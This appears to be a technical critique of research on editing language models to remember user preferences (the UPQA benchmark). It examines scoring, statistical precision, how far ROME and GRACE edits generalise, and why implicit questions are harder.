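Greedy decoding followed by string matching implies that the model generated its own replies without teacher forcing, which is an improvement on the usual editing test. The paper doesn't give the maximum length of a reply, the rule for ending it or the instructions to the fallback judge. It is also unclear whether the string match required the whole reply to be identical to the target or accepted the target anywhere in the reply. The evaluation scripts promised in a code repository should answer these questions.

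Reply length could raise or lower the scores. If the program marked a reply correct whenever the target word appeared anywhere in it, a longer reply would have more chances to pass. "Cycling cycling cycling" would pass, as would "Cycling is your hobby, and so is fishing." If replies were very short, "Cycling" alone would pass, but a good answer to "What should I do this weekend?" might end before it mentioned cycling.

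A short limit on reply length might help to explain why the four models in the detailed comparison so rarely gave the target answer to implicit questions when the preference was in their prompt. A model with "I love to ride my bike" in its prompt would surely mention cycling more often if it had room for a full list of weekend ideas. One of the four, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a short limit would affect it most. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check with the full replies.

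The order of the two checks matters as well. Let $S$ be the share of replies that pass the string match and $J$ the share of the remaining replies that Claude accepts. The score is then

$$S + (1 - S)\,J$$

Claude judges only the replies that fail the string match, so it can accept a good reply that the match missed but can't reject a bad one that passed. If 60% of replies match and Claude accepts a quarter of the rest, the score is 70%. If the string match accepts the target anywhere in a reply and the target is "cycling", then "I can't know your hobby, but many people enjoy cycling" is wrongly counted as correct.

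Huang and colleagues argue that string matching is suitable because UPQA has short answers with clearly defined correct labels. This is reasonable for literal questions, but when a good reply to an implicit question contains neither the target nor a synonym, Claude marks it using instructions that the paper doesn't include. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the entries, so if it misread a persona sentence, it may well accept a reply based on the same misreading.

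Greedy decoding makes the results easy to reproduce, but it hides how narrowly an edit succeeds. In the invented example above, "gardening" had a probability of 0.40, and greedy decoding would produce it every time. Many assistants pick tokens partly at random, so they would produce "gardening" in about four replies out of ten. An edit that makes "cycling" only slightly more probable than the next most likely answer is always marked correct under greedy decoding, although a user might see the other answer almost as often.

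Greedy decoding also explains why Huang and colleagues report standard deviations at or near zero over three runs. The model gives nearly the same replies each time. These deviations don't reflect the uncertainty from testing only 100 entries. For a score of 95% on 100 entries, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so another sample of the same size could easily give 91% or 98%.

### Mentioning a preference and respecting it

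Huang and colleagues measured the acknowledgement rate on PrefEval by having Claude Sonnet 4 check each reply for evidence that the assistant was aware of the user's preference. Claude had to answer "Yes" if the reply indicated awareness "in any way", and "No" only if there was no sign of it.

Suppose the traveller with the severe peanut allergy asks for restaurants in Thailand, and the assistant replies, "With your peanut allergy in mind, try the place by the river. Its peanut curry is excellent." The reply passes under these instructions because it mentions the allergy, even though following its advice could put the user in hospital.

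In the original benchmark, Zhao and colleagues treated acknowledgement as one of four separate yes-or-no checks. Their judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, also checked whether the reply violated the preference, whether it restated the preference incorrectly, and whether it gave any useful help. They then combined the marks into four types of error:

- An unaware violation goes against the preference without mentioning any preference.
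- A hallucination violation goes against the real preference and attributes a different one to the user.
- An inconsistent violation states the right preference and then goes against it.
- An unhelpful response doesn't violate the preference but fails to answer the question, for example because the assistant apologises for not remembering what the user likes.

A reply counts as following the preference only if it contains none of these errors. The next table applies both methods to some invented replies to the traveller. The marks are inferred from the instructions, and an actual judge model might give different ones.

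| Reply | Acknowledges the preference (Huang and colleagues) | Follows the preference (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the allergy, then recommends a peanut curry | Yes | No, inconsistent violation |
| Mentions the allergy, then declines to name any restaurant | Yes | No, unhelpful |
| Recommends a peanut-free kitchen without mentioning the allergy | Uncertain | Yes |
| Calls the user a vegetarian and recommends a peanut curry | Probably no | No, hallucination violation |
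| Calls the user a vegetarian and recommends a peanut-free kitchen | Probably no | Yes |

The last row shows a gap in PrefEval's rules. Inventing a preference counts as an error only if the reply also violates the real one, so a reply can misstate the user's preference and still be marked correct. Zhao and colleagues mainly cared whether the recommendation suited the user, and in this case it does.

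Their instructions for detecting violations are also hard to reconcile with their error types. The printed prompt counts a recommendation that contradicts the preference as a violation if the reply neither gives a reason for it nor acknowledges the preference. Read literally, this would make an inconsistent violation impossible, since that kind of reply does acknowledge the preference. The prompt also allows a conflicting option if the reply acknowledges the preference and explains either the choice or how to avoid the conflict. This exception makes sense when the conflict can be avoided, as with a restaurant that will leave out peanuts on request, but less sense when the reply only offers an excuse.

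Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found inconsistent violations, so the judge must have applied the prompt less literally. These errors appeared when they used methods such as reminding the model to consider the user's preferences. Models then recalled the preference more often but sometimes still recommended something that went against it. The peanut curry reply is an extreme case of this error, which the acknowledgement rate counts as a success.

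The acknowledgement checks also differ. Zhao and colleagues' judge had to quote the sentence that stated a preference, and it answered "No" if it couldn't find one. It was not given the user's real preference, because a separate check compared the quoted statement with the original. Huang and colleagues gave their judge the real preference, which makes a wrong guess about the user less likely to pass, but they also set a looser standard, accepting any sign of awareness. An acknowledgement rate from their experiments is therefore not comparable with a preference-following accuracy from PrefEval, even when both come from the same questions.

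Acknowledgement is still worth measuring, especially for an edited model that has no reminder in its prompt. If the model mentions a peanut allergy without being told about it in the conversation, the edit has evidently had an effect. But the edit may only have taught the model to add "peanut-free" to its replies while it recommends the same dishes as before. A judge that rewards any mention would also reward these replies. Language Interaction Lab (2026) found that judge models rate personalised replies higher than people do, partly because some replies only add a reference to the user's interests.

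## How far do scores fall from literal to paraphrased to implicit questions?

Scores barely fall for some editing methods and drop almost to zero for others, and the same method can do well on one model and badly on another. Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods and in-context editing (ICE) on four open models with 100 UPQA entries. Each cell below gives the percentages of literal, paraphrased and implicit questions, in that order, that received the target answer, averaged over three runs.

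| Method | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100 / 99.7 / 95 | 100 / 96 / 95 | 100 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 94 / 65 |
| LoRA | 100 / 99 / 89.7 | 100 / 82.7 / 54.3 | 100 / 78 / 40 | 100 / 43 / 21 |
| FT-L | 38 / 39 / 36.3 | 43.3 / 46.7 / 48.7 | 36 / 45.3 / 43 | 62 / 54.7 / 41.3 |
| ROME | 98 / 26 / 4 | 100 / 4 / 3 | 100 / 1 / 1 | 100 / 7.3 / 3 |
| GRACE | 100 / 0 / 3 | 100 / 1.7 / 5 | 100 / 0 / 1 | 87.7 / 1 / 3.3 |
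| ICE | 74 / 73 / 3 | 29.7 / 80.3 / 5 | 9.7 / 46.7 / 1 | 63.3 / 74.3 / 3 |

Literal scores are a poor guide to paraphrased and implicit scores. FT-M, LoRA and ROME all reached at least 98% on literal questions with every model, but their scores on implicit questions ranged from 1% to 95%. A developer who tested only literal questions, such as "What's my hobby?", would have had no reason to prefer FT-M to ROME.

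ROME and GRACE lost nearly all their accuracy when the questions were reworded. ROME's best result was on Llama3-8B, where it gave the target answer to 26% of paraphrased questions. Their low implicit scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the edited models can apply a preference, because a model that doesn't answer "cycling" to "What do I enjoy doing in my free time?" is unlikely to use that preference when asked about the weekend.

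On three of the four models, FT-L's score barely fell from literal to implicit questions, but fewer than half of its edits worked even on the literal question. On the fourth, OLMo2-7B, its score fell from 62% on literal questions to 41.3% on implicit ones.

LoRA on Qwen3-8B comes closest to a steady decline, scoring 100% on literal questions, 82.7% on paraphrased ones and 54.3% on implicit ones. FT-M on DeepSeek-7B scored the same on paraphrased questions as on literal ones but 20 points lower on implicit ones, so a model can handle new wordings with no drop in score and still miss some questions that call for the preference indirectly.

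### The choice of model

On Llama3-8B, LoRA scored almost as well as FT-M on implicit questions, at 89.7% against 95%. On OLMo2-7B, LoRA scored 21% and FT-M 65%. Someone who had tested only Llama3-8B might reasonably have picked LoRA, then switched models and found that about four in five implicit questions did not produce the target answer. They could not have predicted this drop from the literal score, which was 100% in both cases.

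It is unclear which OLMo model produced these scores. The table lists "olmo2-7b", but Huang and colleagues' download link leads to OLMo-7B-Instruct, from the previous generation. The table also omits the cluster size, so these edits may have used one wording or several, and the number of wordings affects implicit scores.

Huang and colleagues present results for product questions, such as "Any gear I should buy for my hobby?", in bar charts for six models, without printed values, and not in the table. They say that ROME fails on these questions, as it does on paraphrased and implicit ones, and that FT-M generalises competitively. ROME's failure is a little surprising because the question about gear contains "hobby", the word that the edit uses as its subject. Either the presence of that word isn't enough to make the model apply the preference, or some of the edited models recommended suitable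 gear without naming cycling and were marked wrong.

### How precise is a score from 100 questions?

The small standard deviations that Huang and colleagues report for repeated runs leave out the uncertainty from testing only 100 entries.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines ways of estimating this uncertainty for small test sets. The textbook method takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails at scores of 0% and 100%, where the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. This problem affects 17 of the 72 UPQA scores in the table.

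Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson for a single yes-or-no score from 15 to 100 items. If $\hat p$ is the observed share of correct replies, $n$ the number of questions and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs between the two values of

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

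For 100 questions, this gives the following ranges:

| Score | 95% interval | Example from the table |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% to 100% | FT-M, literal questions, any model |
| 95% | 89% to 98% | FT-M, implicit questions, Llama3-8B |
| 65% | 55% to 74% | FT-M, implicit questions, OLMo2-7B |
| 3% | 1% to 8% | ICE, implicit questions, Llama3-8B |

The intervals for 95% and 65% are far apart, so the difference between the two models is very unlikely to come from the choice of entries. The gap between FT-M and LoRA on Llama3-8B is less certain. Both methods were tested on the same questions, so they should be compared on the entries where one succeeded and the other failed. If we round LoRA's score to 90%, FT-M failed on five entries and LoRA on ten.

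If LoRA also failed on all five entries that FT-M failed, the methods differed on only five entries, and FT-M succeeded on all of them. Two equally good methods would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. If none of the failures overlapped, the methods differed on 15 entries, with FT-M succeeding on ten and LoRA on five. Two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The published averages don't show how much the failures overlapped.

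Even the Wilson intervals may be too narrow, because they treat entries as independent, and ten entries about pets may well succeed or fail together. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignore such grouping are unreliable. The intervals also don't account for marking errors, which probably matter most for implicit questions, where Claude is more likely to decide the mark. Arawjo warns against running statistics on a judge model's raw marks, even when the judge agrees well with people, and suggests correcting them with a random sample marked by hand. Arawjo's software for this needs at least 15 hand-marked replies, which would take an afternoon for each of the main UPQA results.

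### What would the unedited model have scored?

A score after editing is hard to interpret without the score before it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that the unedited Llama2-7B correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three datasets commonly used to test fact edits. They then built a new test from questions that each model had answered wrongly, but the unedited models still answered some reworded versions correctly.

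The UPQA table has no row for the unedited models, and the bar charts include them but again without printed values. An unedited model is unlikely to guess a stranger's hobby from "What's my hobby?", so its score on literal questions was probably low. This is less certain for implicit questions, because some of them hint at the target answer.

GRACE offers a rough substitute, since Hartvigsen and colleagues designed it to leave the model's reply unchanged when a question falls outside the radius of every stored edit. It scored at most 2% on paraphrased questions and at most 5% on implicit ones, which suggests that most of these questions fell outside the radius and that the unedited models rarely gave the target answer. If so, nearly all of FT-M's 95% on Llama3-8B comes from the edit.

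This inference could be somewhat off. In the earlier test on hallucinations, GRACE scored well below the unedited models on reworded questions, which shouldn't happen if it never changes the answers to them. Some of those questions required a "yes" or "no", so GRACE may have returned the stored answer where it didn't fit. On UPQA, that kind of interference would raise the score, because the stored answer is the target. But if GRACE sometimes garbles a reply instead, the unedited models might have scored higher than it did.

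In-context editing also performed differently on the same test. With facts, it was one of the two best methods on the edited question and the only one that clearly improved answers to reworded questions. With preferences, it scored between 9.7% and 74% on literal questions.

### Does 3% mean that the prompt had no effect?

With the user's own sentence in the prompt, three of the four models scored higher on paraphrased questions than on literal ones, although one would expect the literal questions to be easiest. DeepSeek-7B went from 9.7% on literal questions to 46.7% on paraphrased ones, and Qwen3-8B from 29.7% to 80.3%. The prompt contained the same information about the user both times, so the difference must come from the wording of the questions, the form of the replies or the marking.

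Wording probably affects the scores. "What's my food preference?" is an odd question, while "What kind of food do I like best?" is close to the stored sentence, "My favorite food is ice cream." Some questions might also affect the scores by making a model more likely to start its reply with a long preamble or a remark about privacy. A literal score of 9.7% doesn't mean that DeepSeek-7B could use the preference only 9.7% of the time.

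Huang and colleagues argue from the scores on direct questions that reliable personalisation requires changing the weights. The scores on paraphrased questions weaken that argument. One sentence in the prompt beat ROME and GRACE on all four models. It also beat LoRA on OLMo2-7B, by 74.3% to 43%, and came within three points of it on Qwen3-8B. Only FT-M was clearly better than the prompt on all four models.

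On implicit questions, the prompted models almost never gave the target answer. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' results on PrefEval, where models followed a preference with about 80% accuracy, without any reminder, when it was stated close to the question. The models they tested included Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Huang and colleagues call Llama3-8B. PrefEval questions don't ask for the preference either, and a generic reply usually violates it.

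Part of the difference may come from how replies are marked. A PrefEval reply only has to be helpful and respect the preference, while a UPQA reply has to give the target answer or something the fallback judge accepts. A prompted model that sends a dog owner to a dog-friendly beach without saying why would probably fail on UPQA.

However, a strict target can't easily explain the whole result. In-context editing and GRACE have the same implicit scores on every model when rounded to whole numbers (3%, 5%, 1% and 3%). If GRACE stands in for the unedited model, adding the preference to the prompt made no difference to the rounded scores. Even a very strict marker should have found a few more mentions of cycling in the replies when the prompt mentioned the user's bike.

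Perhaps the replies ended before the models got to the preference. Or a mistake in the code may have left the preference out of the prompt for implicit questions. There is no direct evidence of this, but the match with GRACE is close enough to make it worth checking. Huang and colleagues state that their repository includes the evaluation outputs, so anyone could read the replies to find out.

For now, the 3% is weak evidence that prompting fails on implicit questions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompting may already work well in short conversations. FT-M did change the models' behaviour a great deal, since it produced the target answer up to 95% of the time under the same marking. However, an edited model could also do this by giving its target answer to every question. A fairer comparison would give a judge the preference, the question and the reply, and ask whether the reply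 suits the user. An edited model that answers only "cycling" might then lose some of its lead over prompting.

### Edits made from survey answers

Huang, Chen and Yen report scores for unedited models. For each of their 30 survey respondents, they edited a model with 200 of that person's answers, then checked whether it gave the same answers as that person to the original questions and to paraphrases. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched.

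| Model and method | Edited questions | Paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 39.65 | 41.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ROME | 39.28 | 40.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 89.67 | 64.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 89.47 | 66.33 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 27.18 | 23.92 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 97.35 | 47.83 |

With AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 8B, editing raised scores by 49.8 points on the edited questions and 25.3 points on paraphrases, so about half of the gain carried over. The ratio of the raw scores is higher, at about three quarters, because the unedited model already matched about 40% of the answers. It could do so because the survey offers a short list of options. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit scored higher on the edited questions, but only about a third of the gain carried over. Higher scores on the edited questions did not go with better generalisation on UPQA either.

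The loss on paraphrases is much larger than FT-M's loss of 0.3 points on Llama3-8B in UPQA, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the editing methods, models and questions all differ. Survey answers such as "Worry a little" are also easy to confuse with their neighbours on the scale, while answers such as cycling and chess are easy to tell apart. The number of edits may also matter. ROME, which handles one edit at a time, gave no benefit after storing 200 survey answers, although it scored at least 98% on literal questions in UPQA.

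Huang, Chen and Yen also tested whether the edits helped with questions they had not used for editing. Accuracy on the same person's other answers rose from 33.38% to 44.67%, and it improved for all 30 respondents. The researchers chose the 200 answers by grouping questions with similar internal representations. They used 18 groups for this test and 13 for the table's AlphaEdit figures on Llama 3.1 8B. With 18 groups, AlphaEdit scored 88.72% on edited questions and 64.55% on paraphrases, so the number of groups made little difference to these scores.

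When the prompt included the respondent's demographic details and three most relevant earlier answers, the unedited model reached 44.60% accuracy. A paired test across respondents found no evidence of a difference from editing ($p = 0.94$). Combining the edit with the prompt raised accuracy to 47.00% ($p = 0.00013$ compared with the prompt alone), so the edit added something that the three retrieved answers did not. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 51.51% with the same information in its prompt, so a stronger model with a good prompt was the better option on this test for anyone free to choose the model.

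It is less clear how much of the 11-point gain reflects the individual respondent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 43.89% with no information about the respondent, almost as much as the edited Llama model. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 37.63% under the same condition, so general ability isn't a simple explanation. Still, a model can evidently get close to 44% by guessing how people tend to answer surveys. Editing Llama 3.1 8B with 200 real answers could have taught it to guess in a similar way, or just to state one of the options in the expected form.

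A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. For ten respondents, Huang, Chen and Yen edited the model with 120 answers on a single topic. Accuracy on other questions about that topic rose by 1.6 points on average, improving for three people and declining for four. On different topics it rose by 3.5 points on average and improved for nine of the ten people. If the edits had mainly taught the model what a person thinks about a topic such as gun control, accuracy should have risen most on other questions about guns. Editing the model with one respondent's answers and testing it on another's would show how much of the gain is specific to the respondent.

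## Why are implicit questions harder than literal ones?

An edited model can fail an implicit question because nothing in the question activates the edit, or because the model recalls the preference but doesn't turn it into advice. It can also give good advice that the test marks as wrong. All three lower the score, so the score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Paraphrased questions help separate the causes. "What do I enjoy doing in my free time?" has the same short answer as "What's my hobby?", so the model doesn't have to give advice and the answer is easy to mark. ROME's score on Llama3-8B fell from 98% on literal questions to 26% on paraphrased ones, most likely because the new wording didn't activate the edit. FT-M on DeepSeek-7B lost nothing on paraphrased questions but 20 points on implicit ones, which suggests a problem with using the preference or with the marking. This separation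 is rough because implicit questions are usually also further from the edited wording than paraphrases are.

### How much of ROME's change reaches a new question

The layer that ROME edits computes a key $k$ for each token, which is a long list of numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$. The product $Wk$ is the layer's output for that token. Let $k_*$ be the key of the edit's subject, read at the subject's last token, and let $v_*$ be an output that makes the model produce the target answer. Meng and colleagues look for a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise fits the layer's existing keys $K$ and values $V$ as well as possible:

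$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

They assume that the original matrix already solves this problem without the extra condition, which means that $WKK^T = VK^T$. Adding the condition, with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, gives $\hat W KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ leaves

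$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which is why the method's name includes "rank-one". In practice, nobody can list everything a layer has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

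The effect on any other input follows from these two formulas. For a new key $k$, the edited layer returns

$$\hat W k = Wk + a(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad a(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the full change that the edit makes for its own subject. Every other input receives the same change multiplied by $a(k)$. In the simplest case, every key has length 1 and keys are spread evenly in all directions, so $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Then $a(k)$ is $k_*^T k$, the overlap between the two keys, which equals 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys at right angles.

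Suppose that "Which hobby do I have?", a close rewording of the edited question, produces a key with an overlap of 0.95, and that no token in "What do I enjoy doing in my free time?" has an overlap above 0.1. The rewording then receives 95% of the change and the free-time question at most 10%. Suppose also that the model's score for "cycling" is 5 points below that of the highest-scoring alternative before the edit, and that the full change adds 8 points. After the edit, "cycling" leads by 3 points on the edited question and by 2.6 points on the rewording. On the free-time question, it gains at most 0.8 points and remains at least 4.2 behind. If these two answers were the only options, the probability of "cycling" would be about 95% on the edited question, 93% on the rewording and at most about 1.5% on the free-time question.

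In this example, "cycling" is the top answer only if the overlap exceeds 5/8, so a paraphrase that receives half of the change may fail as completely as one that receives none. This is why a score can drop sharply when the wording moves away from the subject. The numbers are invented, and later layers of a real model don't pass on a change in exact proportion.

### Paraphrases that keep the subject

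The word "hobby" should receive most of the change wherever it appears in a question. To ensure this, Meng and colleagues average the subject's key over 20 short random texts placed before the subject. This helps the edit work when the words around the subject change, but not when a question leaves the subject out.

ROME's reputation for handling paraphrases comes from tests that keep the subject. To write a paraphrase for CounterFact, Meng and colleagues put the same subject into another sentence template for the same relation. ROME scored 96.4% on these paraphrases with GPT-2 XL and 99.1% with GPT-J. In both printed UPQA entries, however, the paraphrased question drops the subject. "Hobby" becomes "enjoy doing in my free time", and "food preference" becomes "kind of food do I like best". ROME scored between 1% and 26% on UPQA's paraphrased questions.

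Part of this contrast comes from scoring, because CounterFact only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. The role of the subject would be easy to check separately, because UPQA probably contains some paraphrased questions that keep the subject, since Claude was asked only for a natural rewording. If overlap is the main cause, ROME should do much better on those questions than on paraphrases that drop the subject.

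An edit may not affect the answer even when the question names the subject, as ROME's failure on product questions suggests. ROME chooses $v_*$ to make the model produce "cycling" after the edited question, and that calculation doesn't involve shopping. But ROME edits of facts can influence text that doesn't ask for the fact. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Pierre Curie's work in medicine, the model continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie" by crediting him with the first vaccine. After another edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed it near Loch Lomond. These are selected examples, and both prompts name the subject.

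Fine-tuning has a wider reach for a related reason. If $k_t$ is the key at token $t$ of the edited question and $g_t$ is the error signal that reaches the layer there, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the matrix by $-\eta \sum_t g_t k_t^T$. A new key $k$ then receives

$$-\eta \sum_t g_t\,(k_t^T k)$$

The change again depends on overlap, but with all the tokens of the edited question, not just its subject. The last token before the answer is probably important, because the model's internal state is similar whenever it is about to answer a short question. This similarity may be why FT-M reached up to 95% on implicit questions that don't mention the subject. It would also make the model prone to edit overfitting.

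### GRACE's matching radius

GRACE applies a change completely or not at all. For a new question with activation $h$, it finds the nearest stored activation, or key, $k_i$, which has a replacement value $v_i$ and a radius $\epsilon_i$, and applies this rule:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \lVert h - k_i \rVert < \epsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the original layer. Hartvigsen and colleagues use Euclidean distance, and for models that generate text they compare only the activation at the last token of the prompt. For two activations of length 1 with overlap $c$, the distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$, so we can reuse the invented overlaps from above. In a real model, the overlaps would differ between ROME and GRACE because the two methods take their keys from different tokens.

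| Question | Overlap | Share of ROME's change | Distance | GRACE with a radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's my hobby?" (edited) | 1 | 100% | 0 | Stored value |
| "Which hobby do I have?" | 0.95 | 95% | 0.32 | Stored value |
| "What do I enjoy doing in my free time?" | 0.1 | 10% | 1.34 | Original output |
| An unrelated question | 0 | 0% | 1.41 | Original output |

A radius of 1.35 would include the question about free time, but the unrelated question is only 0.06 further away, so a slightly larger radius would return "cycling" for almost any question. A radius works well only if the model represents the two wordings of the hobby question as more similar to each other than to other questions.

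Hartvigsen and colleagues found this trade-off when they made 3,000 edits to a small question-answering model. Larger initial radii improved its answers to unseen rewordings but interfered more with its other answers. Middle layers also seemed to generalise better than early or late ones. GRACE can also adjust a radius as edits arrive. If a new edit falls near a stored one and has the same answer, GRACE widens the old radius. If the answers differ, it shrinks the old radius and adds a new entry. In another experiment, this let it store 1,000 edits with 137 keys.

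If most of UPQA's paraphrased questions fell outside the radius, as GRACE's scores suggest, implicit questions would be harder still. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE edits behaviours in isolation. For example, if an edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

### Recalling a preference and then using it

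Even when an implicit question activates the edit, the model has to take several steps to use it. To answer "What should I do this weekend?" well, it has to identify the user's hobby as relevant, retrieve the fact that the hobby is cycling, and infer what a cyclist might enjoy doing at the weekend. It often has to do this without writing out any of the steps.

Early research on editing facts ran into a similar difficulty. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues introduced MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions whose answers depend on an edited fact. Editing methods that let models recall the new facts accurately failed badly on these questions. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* used another test set, RippleEdits, to show that edits did not consistently change related answers.

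In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) used edits such as one that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, then asked questions such as which college the founder of Microsoft attended. Editing GPT-J with ROME raised the average probability of the correct answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, but it raised the probability of the edit's target, here "Steve Jobs", from 0.3% to 41.0%. The question activated the edit, but the model often answered with the founder's name instead of going on to name the college.

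UPQA marks this mistake as correct because the reply contains the target answer. A model that answers "Cycling" to the weekend question gets credit for recalling the preference, even though it hasn't turned the preference into advice. UPQA's implicit questions therefore test the third step only weakly, and FT-M's high scores don't show whether the edited models can plan a weekend for a cyclist.

### Two-step questions without written reasoning

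Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested more directly whether models can combine facts they recall. They trained four models on invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. In "latent" reasoning, the model answers immediately, without writing out the intermediate step. The training included 450 chains of facts with worked two-step answers, and the test used 243 other chains whose facts the models had learned only separately. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly, but their immediate answers to the two-step questions were no better than chance.

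A preference edit is closer to another of their experiments, in which only one of the two facts was new. They taught Llama 3 8B Instruct, also one of the UPQA models, facts such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked when that language was released. The model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the relevant real-world facts about 65% of the time. It would have scored roughly 64% if it had combined every pair it could recall, but it scored about 20%.

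Similarly, a model that stores a user's love of cycling already knows a lot about cycling from its original training, so the 20% result is a more relevant comparison than the chance-level result with two new facts. Even so, the question about the programming language is easier in one respect, because it refers to the fact that the model has to look up. "Any gear I should buy for my hobby?" also refers to the stored fact, but "What should I do this weekend?" contains no hint that a hobby matters.

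Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how the model represents the intermediate answer. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" produces an internal state suited to writing "Hay", but perhaps not to looking up where Hay was born. Storing the first fact in earlier layers and the second in later ones, so that the model could look them up in order, did not help. Neither did training the model to represent the intermediate name internally. ROME might have the same weakness, because it chooses $v_*$ to make the model write "cycling", and a state suited to writing that word may be a poor starting point for reasoning about bike lights.

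In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of failure in small models trained from scratch on artificial facts. The models saw some facts both individually and in two-step questions, and others only individually. They eventually learned to answer new two-step questions, but only if the second step used a fact they had seen in other two-step questions. The first step could use a fact they had seen only individually.

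In these models, the lower layers worked out the intermediate answer in either case. For a single fact, these layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers only had to convert it into output. The upper layers could look up a second fact only if it had appeared as a second step in training. Reusing the same weights in both halves of the model largely removed the problem.

If this carries over to large models, preference edits involve the easier order of steps. The first step uses the new fact that the user likes cycling, and the second uses what the model already knows about cycling. But the small models learned to combine facts in this order only late in a long training run, whereas an FT-M edit takes a fraction of a second. An edit might not produce a representation of "cycling" that the rest of the model can use in the same way as the word itself.

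Size and training also matter. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on what may be the simplest possible two-step question. Each test listed three birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for a year. None of the models reliably beat guessing when answering directly, even with all the facts in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues had some success with Llama 3 8B when the facts were in the prompt, so this isn't a fixed limit for models of that size.

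The strongest current models are much better at inference from facts they already know. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, while Anthropic's older Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. More recently, Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was far better at such questions than its GPT-5.6 Sol. The models in the UPQA experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their difficulty with inference may be weak evidence about edits to stronger models, though a stronger model would still need an edit that the question activates.

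### Does reasoning aloud help?

Writing out the reasoning clearly helps models answer two-step questions about facts. The four models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts answered well when they could write out the intermediate step. Once a model has written "Russ is married to Hay", Hay's name is part of its input, and a question about Russ's spouse becomes an ordinary question about Hay.

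For a preference edit, the benefit of reasoning before answering should depend on what the model writes. If it begins with "The user's hobby is", it has named the subject of the edit, so ROME's change should apply at the word "hobby" at almost full strength, and the implicit question becomes close to a literal one. But if it begins with "The weekend is a good time to relax", nothing in the text brings up the preference, and more reasoning of this kind won't help. A developer could instruct the model to list what it knows about the user's hobbies, food and family before it answers. With GRACE, even this may fail unless the resulting text produces an activation within the stored radius.

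Huang and colleagues did not compare replies with and without written reasoning. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which normally reasons before it answers, had no clear advantage on implicit questions. This isn't strong evidence against written reasoning, because the edit may have caused the model to skip its reasoning, or the reply may have ended too soon. The experiments on facts make it likely that reasoning can help with the inference, but nobody has shown that it makes an edited model identify when a preference is relevant.

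### How much of the fall comes from the test?

Scores would still fall somewhat from literal to implicit questions even if the model used the preference perfectly, because UPQA stores a single target answer for questions that have several good answers.

Strict marking can miss correct answers even to factual questions. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct 2,000 questions from zsRE's specificity test. A judge model found that about 33% of Llama's answers agreed in meaning with the stored ones. On those questions, Llama scored 0.5% on a strict test that required every token of the stored answer to be the model's top choice. A correct answer can fail this test if the model writes "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", or starts with a phrase such as "The answer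 is".

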